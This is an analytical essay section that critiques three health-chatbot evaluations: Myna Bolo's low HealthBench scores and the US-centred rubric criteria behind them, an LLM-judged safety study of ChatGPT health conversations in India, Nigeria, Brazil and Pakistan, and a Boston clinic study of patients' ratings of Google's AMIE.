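### Why Myna Bolo scored low

Dey, S and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rubric*, tested Myna Bolo on HealthBench. They found 637 conversations about sexual and reproductive health and used the 330 that consisted of a single question. Myna Bolo answered 244 of them (74 per cent). The other 86 mostly concerned places its documents did not cover, such as Egypt or Germany, or asked for specialist information such as diagnostic codes.

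The researchers report that the 244 answers scored consistently low, although local health workers had rated several highly. They attribute the low scores to HealthBench's Western assumptions and give seven examples, each with one rubric criterion. The last column of the table is a separate assessment of the mismatch.

| Question | Myna Bolo's answer | HealthBench criterion | Likely reason for the mismatch |
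|---|---|---|---|
| Is it legal to breastfeed in public? | Yes, in India | Mentions US legal protection | American default |
| What does a contraceptive coil (IUD) cost? | Free in government hospitals; 150–300 rupees from a pharmacy | Gives US insurance cover and prices up to $3,500 | American default |
| What does IVF cost? | 100,000–250,000 rupees a cycle | Gives prices for several world regions | No location in the question |
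| Which fish are safe in pregnancy? | Rohu, katla, pomfret and others | Lists seven high-mercury fish to avoid | Partly the rubric, partly the answer |
| What can I take for depression after birth? | Herbal tea, turmeric milk, meditation; see a doctor if it lasts | Names antidepressants | A poor criterion and a thin answer |
| Is it normal for my period to be two weeks late? | Common causes; a test "if there's a chance" | Recommends a test if sexually active | Strict grading and weak advice |
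| "heavy bleed 48 need red flags??" | Advice on bleeding for 48 hours | Advice for a woman aged 48 | Ambiguous wording |

The questions about breastfeeding and the IUD are the strongest evidence for the researchers' case. A woman in Mumbai has no use for American insurance rules, and adding them would make the answer worse. But the questions don't name a country. The doctors who wrote the rubric could not know that the user lived in India, while Myna Bolo could assume it because it serves only one community. The low scores show that HealthBench is a poor test of a local chatbot. The same reply from a global chatbot might deserve a low score, because it would have assumed without evidence that the user lived in India.

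The fish answer is less convincing. It rightly names fish that people can buy in India, but the criterion required fish to avoid, and it names none. Some of the seven species on the American list may be unfamiliar in Mumbai, but people there eat shark, which is on the list, and *surmai*, a close relative of the listed king mackerel. A local rubric should still require a warning that gives the names fish sellers use.

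The woman asking about depression had given birth two weeks earlier, was crying every day and could not sleep. She did not know how to find therapy or whether she could see a doctor, and she wanted medicine, perhaps herbal. Dey and colleagues argue that a chatbot should not suggest prescription drugs and that the drugs in the criterion are not available in India, at least without a prescription. But Americans need a prescription for them too, and a chatbot can mention that a doctor can prescribe antidepressants without prescribing them itself.

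Myna Bolo's reply has more serious problems than the missing drug names. It calls the user's feelings normal and tells her to see a doctor or therapist only if they don't go away. It doesn't ask whether she has thought about harming herself or the baby, or tell her how to reach a doctor, although she had said she was unsure how. The suggestions of herbal tea and turmeric milk accommodate her request, so the reply might seem culturally competent. It may still have deserved its low score, even if this criterion was a bad reason for it.

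The researchers defend the answer about the late period by citing the taboo on premarital sex in India. "If there's a chance" lets a woman consider a test without saying that she has had sex. This is a good reason to accept different wording, and a judge that insisted on "sexually active" was too literal. But Myna Bolo mentions pregnancy last of five causes, suggests that she "think about" a test, and tells her not to worry too much. "If you could be pregnant, take a test this week" would have been just as discreet and more useful.

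The question about heavy bleeding has little to do with culture. "48" could be an age or a number of hours in any country, and the best reply would cover both or ask which she meant.

Two of the seven examples clearly show an American rubric penalising a locally correct answer, and the fish example partly does. These examples establish that the problem exists, but not how common it is, because the paper gives no overall score and seven examples are less than 3 per cent of the 244 answers. The paper also gives only one criterion for each example and no weights, so readers cannot recalculate any example's score.

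The researchers also had an interest in the result. Two co-authors chose the themes and examples, and the charity behind the chatbot checked them. Other co-authors worked for the charity. According to Emory University (2025), the senior researcher, Azra Ismail, had worked with the charity's founder, Suhani Jalota, to develop the chatbot. Jalota is also a co-author. The researchers' knowledge of the community helped them spot the American assumptions, but outside clinicians might have judged the answer about depression more harshly. The questions were also in English, so the test did not cover the Hinglish that most of the women prefer.

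### Criteria that depend on place and date

Dey and colleagues propose keeping HealthBench but adding "region-aware, date-stamped, property-based checks". A property-based check describes what a good answer must do instead of listing the exact facts it must contain. For the IUD question, it might require the current cost in the user's public health system and a typical private price. Someone would then supply the figures for India and the date they were correct.

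This would work well for laws, prices and drug availability, which vary by country and go out of date. It would have fixed the breastfeeding and IUD criteria without lowering the standard for either answer. If a question gives no location, the criterion could give credit for stating the assumed country or asking where the user lives.

However, region is a poor substitute for culture. Two women on the same street in Mumbai may pay the same for an IUD but disagree about whether their religion allows sterilisation. A rubric with the right Indian prices would not detect Myna Bolo's error about Islamic teaching, or a reply that used the wrong word for "you".

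A local rubric could also reward weak medical care. If its writers decided that herbal tea was an appropriate Indian answer to depression after birth, a chatbot could score higher by recommending it without reducing the woman's risk. Criteria on prices and drug availability should vary by region, but every rubric should require the chatbot to ask about self-harm. Safety should have its own score for the same reason.

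The researchers expect their approach to keep results comparable between models. That should hold if they grade every model against the same Indian rubric. Comparing a score in India with one in Brazil would be harder, since one country's local facts may be easier to get right than the other's.

The researchers have not tested the proposal. Independent clinicians could write Indian versions of the criteria, and the same judge could then score the 244 answers again. The change in the scores would show how much American assumptions had affected them. If most scores stayed low, the problem would lie mainly in the answers or in how long HealthBench expects them to be.

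### Real ChatGPT conversations in four countries

Many more people ask a general chatbot than use Myna Bolo, which serves one community. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* The histories run to February 2026 and contain 202,590 conversations, of which 15,555 were about health.

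An LLM judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored the safety of each reply from 1 to 7. Each conversation received the score of its lowest-scoring reply and counted as high-risk if that score was 3 or below. The judge then rescored some of the conversations using a profile of the user, with details from earlier chats such as illnesses, family and finances. The figures are percentages of conversations rated high-risk.

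| Country | All health conversations | Those with a profile, scored without it | The same, scored with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 21.5 | 29.3 | 44.4 |
| Nigeria | 20.6 | 38.3 | 51.8 |
| Brazil | 22.3 | 26.1 | 42.7 |
| Pakistan | 26.3 | 36.5 | 51.1 |

About one in four conversations that looked safe without the profile became high-risk with it. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella give the example of fasting, which carries little risk for a healthy adult but could be dangerous for someone with an ulcer. An answer to the question about the Shivratri fast could be correct about the festival and respectful of the person's faith, yet unsafe because it ignored an illness they had mentioned a month earlier.

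These rates are uncertain. Each conversation is scored by its worst reply, so longer conversations are more likely to be rated high-risk. If each reply had a 3 per cent chance of a low score, independently of the others, about 22 per cent of conversations with eight replies would be rated high-risk. One of the researchers read 128 of the flagged conversations and found a concrete fault in each, but no clinician checked the judge's scores. The profile may also have made the judge more likely to find fault, since the judge's instructions asked whether the reply was safe for this particular person. Giving the judge another user's profile would show how much of the increase came from this effect.

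The study did not measure cultural fit, but how it judged home remedies is relevant. The judge did not consider a remedy unsafe merely because it was traditional. The judge rated a spice mix for a chronic illness as high-risk because ChatGPT had recommended it without suggesting a visit to a doctor, but did not rate a herbal drink for a simple cough as high-risk. Judging remedies by their likely harm is compatible with respect for tradition.

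Failure to refer people to a professional was one of the two most common faults, appearing in 56 of the 128 conversations. Myna's users, by contrast, complained that the chatbot sent them to a doctor too readily. Both criticisms can be right, because a reply that only says "see a doctor" may satisfy a safety rubric but be useless to a woman who cannot get to one. A better reply would say how urgent the problem is, what she can safely do meanwhile and where she can get free or remote care. The safety scores don't measure whether ChatGPT's users would have found its referrals practical, or whether they followed them.

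The volunteers were crowdworkers comfortable enough with technology to export their histories, and those in India and Pakistan were mostly young men. The results therefore don't represent the four countries. The results also come from older models than those available now. The researchers found that the high-risk rate rose with each main version from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, although GPT-5.2 did better in India and Nigeria.

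### Asking patients in a Boston clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) asked 100 patients at a primary care clinic in Boston what they thought of their conversations with AMIE, a Google system that takes a medical history and suggests possible diagnoses. Each patient had a text conversation with AMIE before an urgent appointment. A doctor watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety. Neither the ChatGPT study nor the HealthBench test asked users what they thought of their own conversations.

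Patients and doctors both mostly rated AMIE favourably, but doctors gave higher ratings on all four items that both groups scored: understanding the patient's concerns, addressing them, showing empathy and looking after the patient's welfare. Fewer than half of the patients thought AMIE would keep their information confidential or found it honest and trustworthy. Patients also gave lower ratings for trust than actors had in earlier simulations. Ratings from doctors and simulated patients may therefore both give too favourable a picture of how real patients feel.

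The ratings Brodeur and colleagues discuss cover qualities such as politeness, listening, empathy and trust. The researchers do not discuss whether patients felt AMIE had considered their background, beliefs or family, so the study provides no direct finding on cultural competence.

Even high ratings for cultural competence from these patients would have been hard to interpret. The clinic invited only patients whose records listed English as their primary language, and it left out pregnant women and people seeking help with their mental health. Misunderstandings about language, family and stigma would probably have been more common among the people it excluded. Of the 98 patients in the analysis, about 25 were Black, eight Hispanic and five Asian. Even if all five Asian patients had approved, the true share of Asian patients who would object could still have been as high as 45 per cent.

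A future survey would also need careful wording. If researchers asked only whether the chatbot had taken the patient's background into account, someone with a sprained ankle might say no and be happy with the visit because their background wasn't relevant, while someone whose fast affects their medication might say no because the chatbot had ignored the fast. To separate these cases, researchers could first ask whether anything about the patient's background, beliefs or family mattered to the visit, and then ask those who said yes whether the chatbot had taken it into account.
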